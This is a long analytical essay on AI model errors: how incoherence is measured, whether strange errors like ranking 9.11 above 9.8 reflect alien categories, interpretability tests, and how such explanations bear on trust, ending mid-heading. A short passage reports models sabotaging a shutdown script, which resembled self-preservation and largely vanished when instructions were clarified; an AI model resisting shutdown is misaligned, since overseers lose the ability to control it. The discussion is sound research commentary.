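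Suppose a model answers A eight times and B once. The geometric mean gives A about 0.05 and B about 0.00000000002. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, A has practically all of it. The model's one answer of B has disappeared from its average. If A is correct, the average has no bias, so the whole error counts as variance and error-incoherence is 1. If B is the correct answer, error-incoherence is only 0.125. Graham and colleagues show that for a single question the measure is approximately

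share of answers that differ from the most common one ÷ share of answers that are wrong.

A model that is nearly always right gets the highest possible incoherence score, above the 0.94 for a model that chooses evenly among three options.

The Brier version has a milder form of the same problem. If a model gives the right answer with probability p and always makes the same mistake otherwise, its error is 2(1 − p) and its variance is 2p(1 − p). Its error-incoherence is therefore p, so the model appears more incoherent the more often it is right.

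When researchers pool many questions, dividing a model's departures from its usual answers by its total wrong answers can make stronger models look more incoherent even if they are more consistent. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions ten times. The weak one gives the same wrong answer every time to 50 questions and gets the other 50 right seven times in ten. It departs from its usual answer 150 times and is wrong 650 times, so its incoherence score is 0.23. The strong one gives the same wrong answer every time to ten questions, gets 50 right nine times in ten, and always gets the other 40 right. It departs from its usual answer 50 times and is wrong 150 times, so its score is 0.33. The strong model changes its answer a third as often but scores as more incoherent.

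Graham and colleagues then measured how answers varied in three model families, using four other statistics, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. This is strong evidence against the claim that larger models are less consistent. It is less directly relevant to the finding about reasoning length in Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's models, because Hägele and colleagues mainly asked those models to give a probability for each option.

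Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of "The Hot Mess of AI", replied to an online critic by distinguishing how often a model errs from how much of its error is variance. This distinction makes the paper's measure, the share of error that is variance, more useful for charitable interpretation than for ranking models. If a model answers A eight times and B once, and A is correct, a score of 1 means that B was a lapse from the model's usual answer, so the interpreter has no reason to look for a category that makes B correct. According to *From drift to hot mess failures*, Sohl-Dickstein has since suggested a narrower name for the measure, something like "cross-sample error-consistency".

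### Which attempts to compare

An image classifier such as GoogLeNet gives the same answer every time it processes the same picture. It would label the altered panda picture "gibbon" on every run, so if coherence is measured by consistency across runs, the error would be perfectly coherent whatever its cause.

Statisticians originally defined bias and variance by training a model many times, with different random starting points or different samples of data, and comparing the results. Hägele and colleagues instead kept one model and varied the randomness in its answers. The two methods can classify the same error differently. For example, Nakkiran's adversarial pictures exploited a quirk of one network and almost never fooled newly trained ones. Those errors would look like pure bias across repeated runs of the original network, but retraining would show that they were mostly variance.

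To test an explanation of a classifier's error, an interpreter has to change something rather than just repeat the attempt. She could retrain the network, or she could make the same kind of change to other photographs and see whether the network labels them "gibbon" too. For a language model, she should also vary the format of the question, because a model may give the same answer every time in one format and the opposite answer every time in another.

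### Coherent agents that vary their answers

A person can answer the same question differently at different times without any fault in their reasoning. Asked whether a tomato is a fruit, someone might say yes in a garden and no in a kitchen. Someone who has no preference between still and sparkling water may order each about half the time. Graham and colleagues call these causes of variation ambiguity and indifference, and they point out that most measures of consistency ignore both.

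In one example, several models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a series of problems, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the behaviour largely disappeared once the instructions made clear that accepting the shutdown mattered more than finishing. The models may have been interpreting an unclear instruction differently on different attempts. In another example, researchers forced models to choose which country's citizens to save, and the models chose some countries more often than others. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

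Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected, and "The Hot Mess of AI" presents this as an illustration of incoherence. The model might have no stable view, might be reading the question in two ways, or might have no preference. We can't tell which is true from thirty single-letter answers.

Graham and colleagues tried to exclude ambiguity and indifference by writing 175 short questions, each with one obvious reading and either high stakes or a clear-cut answer. One was whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. The models could answer in their own words, so a model with no opinion could say so every time and count as consistent. The researchers asked each model every question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted each set of 20 answers into groups, putting two answers in different groups if no single agent could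 sincerely hold both.

They scored the groups by entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. H is 0 if all 20 answers are compatible. If they split evenly into two incompatible groups, H is 0.69, and if one answer contradicts the other 19, H is 0.20. Raising e to the power H converts the score into an effective number of positions, which is 2 for the even split.

The 16 ordinary chat models, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4, averaged 0.06, or 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, they kept to a single position on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions. The researchers also tested versions of GPT-4.1 that they had trained further on narrow material, such as insecure computer code. Safety researchers use such models, called narrow finetunes, to study misbehaviour. The finetunes' average scores were between 0.10 and 0.85 higher. The one trained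 on insecure code scored 0.89, or about 2.4 positions per question. When the researchers asked it 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 always gave the same one.

On this evidence, ordinary models rarely contradict themselves when the question is clear and the answer matters, so some of the inconsistency that earlier researchers measured may have come from their questions. But Graham and colleagues chose the questions by their own judgement, and many have answers that developers deliberately train chat models to give, which favours those models. The two most incoherent finetunes had also lost 16 and 20 percentage points on a school mathematics test, so some of their contradictions may reflect general damage.

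Contradictory answers to a clear question suggest that the model had no settled belief for a charitable interpreter to discover. If the question was ambiguous, she should first sort the answers by the reading each one fits, because they may all be correct.

### Consistent answers without a reason

A model that always gives the same wrong answer passes a consistency test, but so would a broken model that answers "B" to everything. The online critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* notes that a rock is also extremely coherent by this definition. The network that answers "teapot" to a meaningless black dot is coherent in the same sense.

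Consistent errors can have an obvious theme that suggests the wrong belief. One finetuned model in Graham and colleagues' experiment was trained on harmless-looking facts that together match the biography of Adolf Hitler. When asked who it is, the model often claims to be Hitler, but it is equally likely to name Hitler when the user asks "Who am I?" This suggests that the training made the model bring up Hitler in any context, rather than making it believe it is Hitler. A person who believed he was Hitler would not usually think that everyone he spoke to was Hitler too.

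The interpreter could discover this only by asking a question for which the two explanations predicted different answers. Asking "Who are you?" another thousand times would have given her more support for the wrong explanation.

### Removing the suspected category

A more direct test is to look for the category inside the model. Researchers first find an internal representation of the category, using evidence other than the error. They then show that it is active when the model makes the error, and suppress it to see whether the error goes away. Finally, they use the explanation to predict errors that nobody has observed yet.

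The best-known attempt concerns a mistake many language models have made, ranking 9.11 above 9.8. In October 2024 the research organisation Transluce investigated this error in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights Meta had published, and found evidence that the model's representations of Bible verses and dates were involved. This suggests the charitable explanation that the model treated the numbers as verses or dates. It would then have a good reason to rank 9.11 higher, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 and 11 September comes after 8 September.

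The evidence for the representations came from a catalogue of the model's neurons, the units whose activity it computes for each piece of text. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained an AI model to write a short description of what each neuron responds to. They report that the descriptions are about as good as a human expert's on automated measures. Because the catalogue covers the whole model, an interpreter who calls a neuron a "Bible verse neuron" is not inventing the label to excuse this one error.

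Transluce's tool showed which of these neurons were active while the model compared the decimals. Suppressing the ones for verses and dates corrected the answer. A user reported a similar repair in a comment on *Introducing Transluce*. The model had claimed that "berry" contains no "rs", which would be a reasonable answer if "Rs" were read as the abbreviation for rupees. The user found active neurons related to currency and Indian cities. After the user suppressed them, the model answered that there were two.

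These repairs are better evidence than just a plausible story about verses or rupees, because they connect the story to something that happened inside the model. Several other explanations are still possible.

The labels may be too specific. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features found inside models, includes a separately discovered feature from the same Llama model with two machine-written descriptions. One is about Bible-style verse references, and the other is "lists and sequences". If the neurons that Transluce suppressed also respond to numbered lists in general, the model may have been treating 9.11 as a list item rather than a Bible verse.

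The repair could also have worked by chance. When a question has only two possible answers, any disturbance that changes a wrong answer corrects it. Suppose suppressing an irrelevant group of neurons has a one-in-ten chance of reversing the answer. Someone who tries 20 such groups has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that "fixes" the error (1 − 0.9²⁰). To guard against this, researchers can choose the group in advance, test it on many pairs of numbers, and compare it with random groups of the same size.

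Neurons that respond to verses might also contribute to the error through interference, without the model treating the numbers as verses. "9.11" could activate these neurons because it looks like a verse reference, and their activity could happen to raise the score of the wrong answer. Suppressing them would then correct the answer even though verse order played no part in the error.

### Predicting new errors

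To tell these explanations apart, researchers need pairs of numbers for which the explanations predict different answers. The simplest rival to the verse and date explanations is that the model compares the digits after the point as if they were whole numbers and concludes that 11 is greater than 8. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) records another model, Qwen2.5-7B, giving this reasoning for the same question. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a related explanation, in which the model receives "9.11" as three chunks ("9", "." and "11") and compares the last chunks. In each pair below, 9.8 is the larger number.

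| Pair | Error expected from date order? | Error expected from verse order? | Error expected from comparing whole numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9.8 and 9.35 | No, there is no such date | Yes | Yes |
| 9.8 and 9.78 | No, there is no such date | No, no chapter 9 is that long | Yes |

The predictions are less strict than the table suggests, since a model that had learned verse order might extend it to verses that don't exist. But if the model made errors as often on 9.78 as on 9.11, the explanation based on verses and dates would add nothing to the simpler one.

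Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, gave the same Llama model five pairs of decimals. Comparing the decimal parts as whole numbers would produce an error on every pair, and so would verse order, since one chapter 7 in the Bible has an 85th verse. Date order would produce an error on four. The model made errors on only two pairs, 9.8 with 9.11 and 10.9 with 10.11. It correctly ranked 8.7 above 8.12, although that pair has the same form as 9.8 and 9.11. So none of the three explanations is enough by itself, at least for this model.

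Sandoval also found that the error depended on the format of the question. The model was wrong every time when he labelled the question and answer "Q" and "A", but right every time when he used a plainer format that ended with "Answer:". Repeating the question in only one of these formats would have made the model look either perfectly reliable or firmly convinced that 9.11 is larger.

He then tried to repair the error by copying activity from a run in the plain format into a run in the failing one. Each of the model's 32 layers has an attention stage, which moves information between parts of the text. Copying the output of this stage at layer 10 corrected the answer, and copying it in the other direction caused the error. This is evidence about where the two runs diverge, but it doesn't show which category the model was using, since the copied activity could contain anything that differed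 between the runs.

The paper also has problems that make its details hard to trust. It states in one place that the repair needs all 32 of the layer's attention heads, the parallel units that make up the stage, and elsewhere that any eight even-numbered heads are enough. It claims that the repair works whenever the error occurs, but in its results the repair worked on only one of the two pairs with errors. It reports a thousand trials for each format, but with the randomness turned off, so repeated trials should add almost no information. The error's dependence on format is simple for others to check, but the theory about even-numbered heads needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

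Researchers can also test rival explanations by intervening on the model's internal activity. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tests how Qwen3-4B-Base compares metric lengths. One hypothesis was that the model tracks the difference between the two numbers separately from the difference between the two units. Another was that it works out the overall size of each quantity. The researchers altered the part of the model's activity that each hypothesis identified and checked whether its answer changed as predicted. The first hypothesis did best at every layer reported, but its rivals also did better than chance.

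If the researchers had tested only one of the losing hypotheses, they would have had a wrong explanation supported by a successful intervention. The Bible-verse explanation could be wrong in the same way. A fair test would suppress verse neurons, date neurons and whatever represents the digits after the decimal point as a whole number, and compare how many errors each intervention removes across many pairs of numbers.

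Some decimal errors may not come from a mistaken comparison. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), researchers asked models which of two numbers in different notations was larger. The models were right only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. But simple probes could identify the larger number fairly accurately from the models' internal activity. If the same is true of 9.11 and 9.8, calling 9.11 larger by the model's own lights would be misleading, because the model would have contained the correct ordering. It also matters whether the model could use that information, as it does with Dennett's owner of an unreadable encyclopaedia. The researchers found that training a model to represent comparisons more clearly also improved its stated answers, which suggests that the internal representations and the answers are connected.

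An error may not always reflect a single category. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) notes that the digits 911 can be a number or a string of characters, depending on context. It tested six models by asking how similar pairs of numbers were, and their answers mixed the two readings. Telling the models which reading to use reduced the mixing but didn't eliminate it. A model comparing 9.11 with 9.8 could likewise be influenced by decimals, dates and verses all at once. It would then have some reason for its answer, but the answer would not be correct under any single category.

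### When suppression changes nothing

If researchers suppress the verse neurons and the model still ranks 9.11 above 9.8, verse order may have had no effect on the answer. But the researchers may also have missed some of the neurons that represent verses, or other parts of the model may have the same effect when those neurons are suppressed.

Researchers can check whether they have removed the category by giving the model a task that requires it, such as putting Bible references in order. If the model can no longer do this but still gets the decimals wrong, the verse explanation is probably false. If it can still order the references, the researchers have not removed the category and can learn little about the error from the failed repair.

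Some interventions fail because they are too destructive. When Sandoval copied the entire activity of a layer from one format to another, the model produced meaningless fragments instead of an answer. This result doesn't count against any explanation of the original error, because the model can no longer compare numbers. Researchers should therefore check that a suppressed model still answers ordinary questions, including comparisons it previously got right. A repair that makes the model rank 9.1 above 9.11 may only make it choose the number with fewer digits, or reverse its answers.

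If suppressing the category doesn't repair the error, an interpreter can't save the charitable explanation just by saying that the category is more widely spread than anyone expected. That may be true, but she has to find the rest of the category and suppress that too, because otherwise she could give the same reply to every failed experiment.

### Noise, artefact or alien category

If a model gives the same wrong answer to a clear question nearly every time, the error is not noise from the random choices it makes when answering. If the error also persists when the model is retrained from other random starting points, it is not a quirk of one particular set of weights. The error could still be an artefact, since networks trained on similar data can share one.

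Suppressing a category in the model can rule out an explanation that merely fits the answers. If the model still makes the error after it has demonstrably lost the ability to use the category, the category was not the cause. If the error disappears, the result is less decisive, because suppression could remove an error caused by interfering features as well as one caused by a correctly applied category.

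Researchers could try to tell whether GoogLeNet's error fits the charitable reading or is an artefact by finding the internal pattern that raises the gibbon score on the altered panda, suppressing it, and then showing the network ordinary photographs of gibbons. If the network became worse at recognising them, the pattern would be part of how it detects gibbons, which would support the charitable reading. If it recognised gibbons as well as before, and the "gibbon" label disappeared only from altered pictures, an artefact would be more likely, unless other patterns in the ordinary photographs had made up for the loss.

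The result may also be mixed, with interference exaggerating a little real evidence. To measure the exaggeration, researchers would have to compare how strongly the network registers the pattern with how much of it the picture contains. They would need to measure the pattern in the picture without relying on the network under test, perhaps by using a separately trained network that stores its features differently. This is easier with Bible verses, since anyone can look up whether 9:11 comes after 9:8.

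## Whether an alien explanation undermines trust

Suppose tests like these show that when a hospital's diagnostic system gives absurd-looking answers, it is responding consistently to a pattern in the scans that no doctor can see. The doctors still have to decide whether to rely on the system more, less or as much as before.

The explanation could lower users' trust by showing that the system never responded to disease in the way they supposed. It could leave their trust unchanged, if all that matters is how often the system is right. Or it could let them use the system more safely, because they would know which of its answers to check.

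Trust here means reliance with good grounds. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the word for a stronger, unquestioning attitude, like that of a climber who has stopped thinking about the rope. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that nobody who helps decide how to use an AI system is entitled to that attitude.

### A property that happened to fit

The most direct argument for trusting less comes from the stop-sign detector in *Making AI Intelligible*. Its makers trained a network on two piles of photographs, one with stop signs and one without, until a light blinked for the first pile and stayed off for the second. Someone might say that we needn't ask what the blink means, because the machine reliably detects stop signs and so a blink is good evidence of one.

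The book replies that nobody has shown the machine to be a reliable detector of stop signs. The machine responds to S, a structural property of the photographs that may be too complicated for any person to grasp. Most photographs in the first pile have S and most in the second lack it, but this doesn't show that the next photograph of a stop sign will have it, because many correlations hold only for a while. We could expect stop signs and blinks to keep occurring together if the signs caused the blinks, but according to the book we have reason to think that S causes them.

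Adversarial examples strengthen the argument. A few bits of coloured tape can make such a system fail on a stop sign that any driver would recognise, so a stop sign can lack S. The book adds that two networks trained with some randomness on the same photographs may classify new ones slightly differently. The networks must then be detecting different properties, which could be very different even though they overlap on the pictures tried so far.

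One argument is that a charitable explanation reduces trust in the detector. Suppose the detector was right not to respond to a stop sign with tape on it, because the sign lacked some feature S. Then its earlier successes were also responses to S, and the driver, who needs to know about stop signs, has lost a reason to rely on them.

The evidence developers collect after training is stronger than the argument implies. If S had matched stop signs only by coincidence, the detector would do no better than guessing on new photographs. Developers routinely hold some photographs back from training to check this. A detector with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would classify 3,000 new photographs without a mistake only about 5 per cent of the time, so a perfect record on 3,000 is good evidence that the error rate is lower. The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues also count against coincidence, because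 the patterns behind many adversarial errors helped new networks classify unaltered photographs.

The contrast between stop signs and S as causes is also too sharp. Light from a sign produces the pattern of pixels that has S, so S can be a link in the causal chain from the sign to the blink. A pattern on the retina plays the same role when a person sees a sign. Whether the detector can be trusted depends on what else can produce S or remove it. If S comes from red paint and eight corners, it should turn up wherever signs look like that. But suppose one city's camera car took every photograph in the first pile, and S comes from a smear on its lens. The detector would pass a test on more photographs from the same car and fail in another city.

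The argument therefore gives a good reason not to trust the detector in untested conditions, but a poor reason to stop trusting it in conditions where it has done well. *Making AI Intelligible* says that the argument is not conclusive. It also tentatively suggests that a good theory of when to treat the blink as evidence would nearly be a theory of what the blink means. That seems plausible, because working out where S will keep accompanying stop signs requires finding out what S is.

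### Roger and the hippopotamus

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, gave a different reason for distrust in a 2020 talk. In his example, a man called Roger is nearly always right about whether photographs show cubes, but once in a while he says that a cube is a hippopotamus. Humphreys thought that such a mistake should shake our confidence in Roger's other judgements about cubes, even if it is too rare to affect his score, and that the same is true of neural networks.

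Rathkopf and Heinrichs build their account of strange errors on this example. A strange error must depend on a difference that people miss or think irrelevant, and it must be one that would strike them as radically wrong if they knew the truth. Their best-known case is the network's labeling the altered panda a "gibbon", but strange errors can also happen without an attacker. Networks get the ordinary photographs in ImageNet-A, a set researchers picked by hand, badly wrong. Conversely, an attack that made a network confuse two breeds of terrier would not produce a strange error, because the answer would be nearly right.

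A radical error requires a long list of possible answers. A test that reports only whether a disease is present has little room for one, but a system that chooses among hundreds of neurological conditions might diagnose meningitis in someone with a brain tumour because of a pattern that nobody can make out. Rathkopf and Heinrichs trace such errors to differences in how people and networks rank the possible answers. Someone unsure whether an animal is an elephant might guess hippopotamus next, whereas a network might rank "hippopotamus" just after "cube".

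Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that counting a system's errors isn't enough to determine how well justified people are in believing its answers. A count is usually enough with a human expert, because we make the same sorts of mistakes ourselves and have a fair idea of what the rest will look like. With a network, someone also has to study what the errors are like. They don't recommend general distrust, which they think rests on the same habit of treating machines like people.

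Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, describe how much people depend on familiar patterns in human mistakes. Human mistakes come at the edges of what someone knows, cluster together, and increase with tiredness. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often admit to not knowing. Safeguards rely on these patterns. Casinos rotate their dealers before they tire, and hospital staff count the instruments after an operation. They argue that language models' mistakes don't cluster by topic and are stated as confidently as their correct answers, so these safeguards will miss many of them.

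Roger's example is persuasive partly because he is a person. If a colleague with a long good record called a cube a hippopotamus, we would worry that he had changed, perhaps because of a stroke, and that we could no longer rely on his record to predict his behavior. A network whose weights stay fixed already had its tendency to make such errors during the period its record covers, so the error is not a sign that the record is out of date.

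Humphreys could reply that the mistake shows Roger never understood cubes. That would matter if we were relying on his understanding, but people also rely on instruments that understand nothing. A bathroom scale that once in 10,000 weighings gave an adult's weight as four kilograms would still be useful, because anyone can see the reading is absurd. If a hospital used a scale with the same fault to set drug doses automatically, the error could kill someone. A radical error is easy to catch when a person looks at the answer and knows roughly what to expect, but it is dangerous when nobody looks or when, as with the tumour, nobody knows the truth.

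Suppose someone explains that Roger says "hippopotamus" whenever a photograph has a faint mark that only he can see, because the teacher who trained him put that mark on pictures of hippopotamuses. If this charitable explanation is true, we learn that his answers about unmarked photographs are sound. But we can't tell which photographs are marked, so we still have to judge his answer about any particular photograph by his overall score. The explanation becomes useful once someone builds a device that detects the mark.

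### Following the better record

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Rathkopf and Heinrichs illustrate it with an oncologist who judges a patient eligible for chemotherapy and an AI system that, given the same data, classifies her as ineligible. The oncologist has been right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and the system in 990. A reliabilist who considers only the number of errors will say the system's answer is better justified, however odd its mistakes are.

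The best argument for following the system is that fewer patients get a wrong decision. Over 1,000 cases, the oncologist makes 50 mistakes and the system makes 10. A hospital that rejected the system because its mistakes were hard to understand would accept 40 more wrong decisions just so the mistakes made sense to its staff.

The argument also holds for the cases where they disagree, though less strongly than the score of 990 suggests. If their mistakes are independent, in 1,000 cases the system alone will be right about 49.5 times (1,000 × 0.99 × 0.05) and the oncologist alone about 9.5 times (1,000 × 0.95 × 0.01). So when they disagree, the system is right about 84 per cent of the time. Someone who knew nothing else about the patient should follow the system, but should not be 99 per cent confident in it.

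The example doesn't suit Rathkopf and Heinrichs's objection, because eligibility is a yes-or-no question and they acknowledge that it isn't clear how a mistake about such a question could be radical. Their objection is stronger when the system chooses among many diagnoses and some wrong answers do much more harm than others.

A reliabilist can allow for this by weighing errors as well as counting them. If each of the system's errors does c times as much harm as one of the oncologist's, the system is still the better choice as long as c is less than 5 (10c < 50). But the hospital has to estimate c from very few errors. Suppose that one in every hundred of the system's errors does 1,000 times as much harm as one of the oncologist's, and the rest do the same harm as the oncologist's. Then c averages about 11, and the system does more than twice as much harm per 1,000 patients as the oncologist.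 There is about a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of the ten errors on record is of the very harmful sort, in which case the hospital would have no warning.

With human experts, people fill this gap with what they know about human mistakes. An oncologist who has made 50 ordinary errors is unlikely to make her next one by confusing a tumour with a broken wrist. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the system's mistakes. This seems to be the soundest version of Rathkopf and Heinrichs's conclusion, and a reliabilist can accept it because it concerns what we can infer about future harm from a short record.

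*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) responds to Humphreys on behalf of reliabilists. Humphreys called mistakes like Roger's "statistically insignificant but serious errors" and held that they can justify no longer judging a system reliable. Durán worries that this asks for more than any theory of knowledge can provide, since every algorithm will sometimes err and some of its errors will be serious. In his example, a forensic expert uses face recognition to place suspects at a crime scene. A rare false match need not discredit the method if the verdict also draws on other evidence, such as DNA, but it becomes a serious problem when the match is the only evidence.

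On Durán's version of reliabilism, a good score is only one ground for relying on an algorithm, along with the quality of the science built into it and the scrutiny its users have given it. After a serious error, he would first run the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the error doesn't recur, it was probably bad luck, and the algorithm can still be judged reliable. If the same error recurs, one of these grounds has failed, and the right response depends on which one.

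A face-recognition system may work well until people start wearing surgical masks. Durán would suspend reliance on it only while they wear them or until someone improves the system. Another network supposedly recognised criminals from their faces with about 95 per cent accuracy, but it contained no account of what makes someone a criminal. Its accuracy was the wrong reason to rely on it, and Durán would require a better reason, drawn from theories of crime. An American system called NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient as misusing prescription drugs because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. No existing check covered this, so he would have doctors review such consequential results against the patient's history.

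This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that one absurd mistake should end all reliance on a system. But Durán's remedies for recurring errors depend on finding out what went wrong. A border guard can suspend reliance on face recognition for travellers in masks because she can see the masks, but nobody can tell by looking at a picture like the altered panda that they should suspend reliance on GoogLeNet. Running the network again doesn't help, since it gives the same answer each time. A reliabilist who wants to use these remedies for strange errors therefore needs the kind of explanation that counting errors was supposed to make unnecessary.

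### A limit on strangeness

Humphreys suggested keeping reliabilism but adding a limit. Scientists would agree on a way to measure how far an answer is from the truth, based on people's judgements of similarity, and on a maximum distance δ. A model g would count as reliable only if g(X) were within δ of an accurate answer for every input X. Calling a hippopotamus an elephant might fall within the limit, but calling a cube a hippopotamus would not. Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider using the same rule to decide which medical systems hospitals may use.

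They object first that the rule covers every possible input, while testers can try only some. At best, testers can report that they have not yet found an answer beyond the limit, which they can already do after careful testing without the rule. The second objection is that the rule would exclude accurate systems that are occasionally strange in favour of less accurate ones that never are. If, in 1,000 cases, one system made ten errors, one of them strange, and another made 40 ordinary errors, the rule would favour the second regardless of how much harm any of the errors did.

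The second objection is more serious, since testers could meet the first by accepting a limit that holds with high probability. Measuring strangeness by similarity also ignores harm, because similar things can have very different effects on people. An app that mistakes a deadly mushroom for an edible one that looks like it stays well within the limit, while one that mistakes a panda for a gibbon in a photo album may exceed it without harming anyone.

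Schneier and Sanders propose something similar for training. Developers could penalise a model more heavily for mistakes that people find less intelligible, so that the remaining mistakes would be more like ours. The objection about untested inputs doesn't apply here, because the proposal doesn't offer a guarantee, and it would make existing safeguards more useful. But it could also make errors harder to notice, since readers may miss a plausible error when they would have caught an absurd one.

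### Referring the cases that cause the errors

An overall error rate doesn't show which cases a system is likely to get wrong. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, and researchers find that 90 of the errors fall among 300 cases that share a feature staff can recognise. The system gets 30 per cent of those 300 cases wrong and about 0.1 per cent of the rest. If staff take over the 300, the system makes ten errors in the remaining 9,700.

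| Cases that staff take over | Cases left to the system | System's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 300 chosen at random | 9,700 | about 97 | 1.0% |
| The 300 recognisable cases | 9,700 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 of those 300, because staff overlook the rest | 9,900 | about 70 | 0.7% |

Knowing where the system fails helps the hospital only if someone else does better on those cases. If staff get 5 per cent of the 300 cases wrong, they add 15 errors, for a total of 25 instead of 100. If the cases are so hard that staff get 30 per cent of them wrong, they add 90 errors, the total is still 100, and the referrals achieve nothing.

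Once pharmacists know that NarxCare makes mistakes because pets' prescriptions appear under their owners' names, they could look separately at records that contain veterinary prescriptions. Similarly, GPT-4 tends to make errors on ciphers when the message has unlikely wording, so a user who expects the hidden message to be a list of unusual names has a good reason to decode it some other way.

The benefit comes from knowing where the errors fall, which doesn't require a charitable explanation. Staff using the network that answers "teapot" to a black dot could pull out every picture with a dot, whether or not the dot had ever been a good sign of a teapot. They could handle errors that are artefacts the same way, if they could recognise the conditions that produce them. A charitable explanation has an advantage if it predicts errors in cases nobody has tried, such as decimals that look like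 Bible verses, provided researchers check the prediction.

The main difficulty is that people cannot recognise many alien categories. In the last row of the table, staff notice a third of the 300 cases and the system still makes 70 errors. If staff believe they have caught every such case and stop checking the others, they may be worse off than before they heard the explanation. When nobody can see the pattern, a second program has to sort the cases, and its errors need studying too.

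Schneier and Sanders mention another remedy, which is to ask a language model the same question several times in slightly different ways and combine the answers. A person would find this repeated questioning unbearable. It works well against errors that vary between attempts, but less well against errors from a category that the model applies consistently. Rewording can still help if it changes which category the model uses. A user who tried both of Sandoval's question formats on 9.8 and 9.11 would at least have known to check.

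The figures don't apply to an attacker, because they describe cases that arrive in the ordinary way. Suppose a fraudster learns how to give a case the feature that the 300 have in common, and staff can't see it. Each of her cases has about a 30 per cent chance of producing an error. If the chances are independent, ten attempts give her a 97 per cent chance of at least one error. If staff can see the feature, she can put it into 3,000 harmless cases and overwhelm staff with referrals.

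She can also look for the errors that remain. Ten errors in 9,700 cases is a low rate for a hospital, but someone with a copy of the system who privately tried 3,000 such cases would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding an error, and could then submit only that case. The HLRS blog post predicts that a new strange error will develop whenever people eliminate an old one. It offers no experiment to support this, but anyone defending a system against attack should plan for it. Knowing the category of a system's errors can therefore justify relying on it more in ordinary cases, but not where people have a motive to fool it.

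### What people do with an explanation

The staff have so far responded sensibly to what they learn, but real users may not. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of open country and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier, with advice from an automated aid. At first they assumed the aid was reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation made them trust the aid and rely on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

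The explanation kept students with a good aid from rejecting it over a few visible errors, but it also made students with a poor aid too forgiving. We would expect this if an explanation makes errors seem less alarming without helping people spot them. Suppose students learn that the aid responds to shapes like a person's, so a bush can set it off. They can now excuse every false alarm, but unless they also look for bushes, they are no better at telling a false alarm from a real soldier.

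A charitable explanation of a strange error could easily have the same effect. A doctor who hears that the system's absurd diagnosis was a sensible response to a real pattern in the scan may think better of the system, even though she has learned nothing that helps her with the next scan. A duller explanation that told her which scans to read herself would be safer. The studies are more than 20 years old and used students and a simple aid, so they show that the effect can occur, but not how large it would be among doctors using current systems.

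Peters and Scharlau argue that researchers have concentrated too much on raising trust. Because AI advice can be wrong, they find it equally interesting to study users' ability to review a particular answer critically, and so to distrust it. By that measure, an explanation succeeds if users reject more of the wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones, even if average trust stays the same. An experiment on charitable explanations would need to record both kinds of rejection, and should give some users a poor system with a persuasive explanation of its errors.

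People can sometimes learn the machine's category. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023; journal version 2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested this with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess solely by playing against itself. They developed a method for extracting concepts from the program's internal workings and looked for ones that went beyond existing human knowledge of the game. They then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

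Four players are too few to show how much a typical expert would gain, and some of the improvement could have come from practice with unusual positions. Still, the result is evidence that people can understand some of what a machine learns without them, and Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is not beyond human grasp. A grandmaster who has learned one of these concepts can follow a move that once looked like a blunder, and may be able to tell when the concept doesn't apply.

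Whether to trust a program despite an alien explanation is much easier to judge in chess than in medicine or photography. Winning is the standard for both AlphaZero and grandmasters, and players can test a strange move by playing on from it. If the move wins, the players were wrong to think it an error, and they have good reason to trust the program more. Explaining why GoogLeNet classified the panda as a gibbon doesn't make the label correct, so the explanation can't raise the network's score in the same way.

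The players could also see everything on the board. To learn the new concepts, they only had to notice different relations between familiar pieces. A radiologist might learn an unfamiliar relation between visible features of a scan in the same way. But she could not learn a pattern made of differences too faint for her eyes, however well someone described it. She would need an instrument that showed her the pattern, and then enough patients with known diagnoses to learn when to rely on it.

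## Whether an alien explanation excuses the error

Suppose a diagnostic system misdiagnoses a patient's brain tumour as meningitis. Researchers later show that the system had responded correctly to a pattern that usually appears in scans of people with meningitis. The finding may help the hospital decide when to rely on the system. But the patient has lost three months of treatment, and she may ask whether the finding excuses anyone for the error.

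### Justification, excuse and exemption

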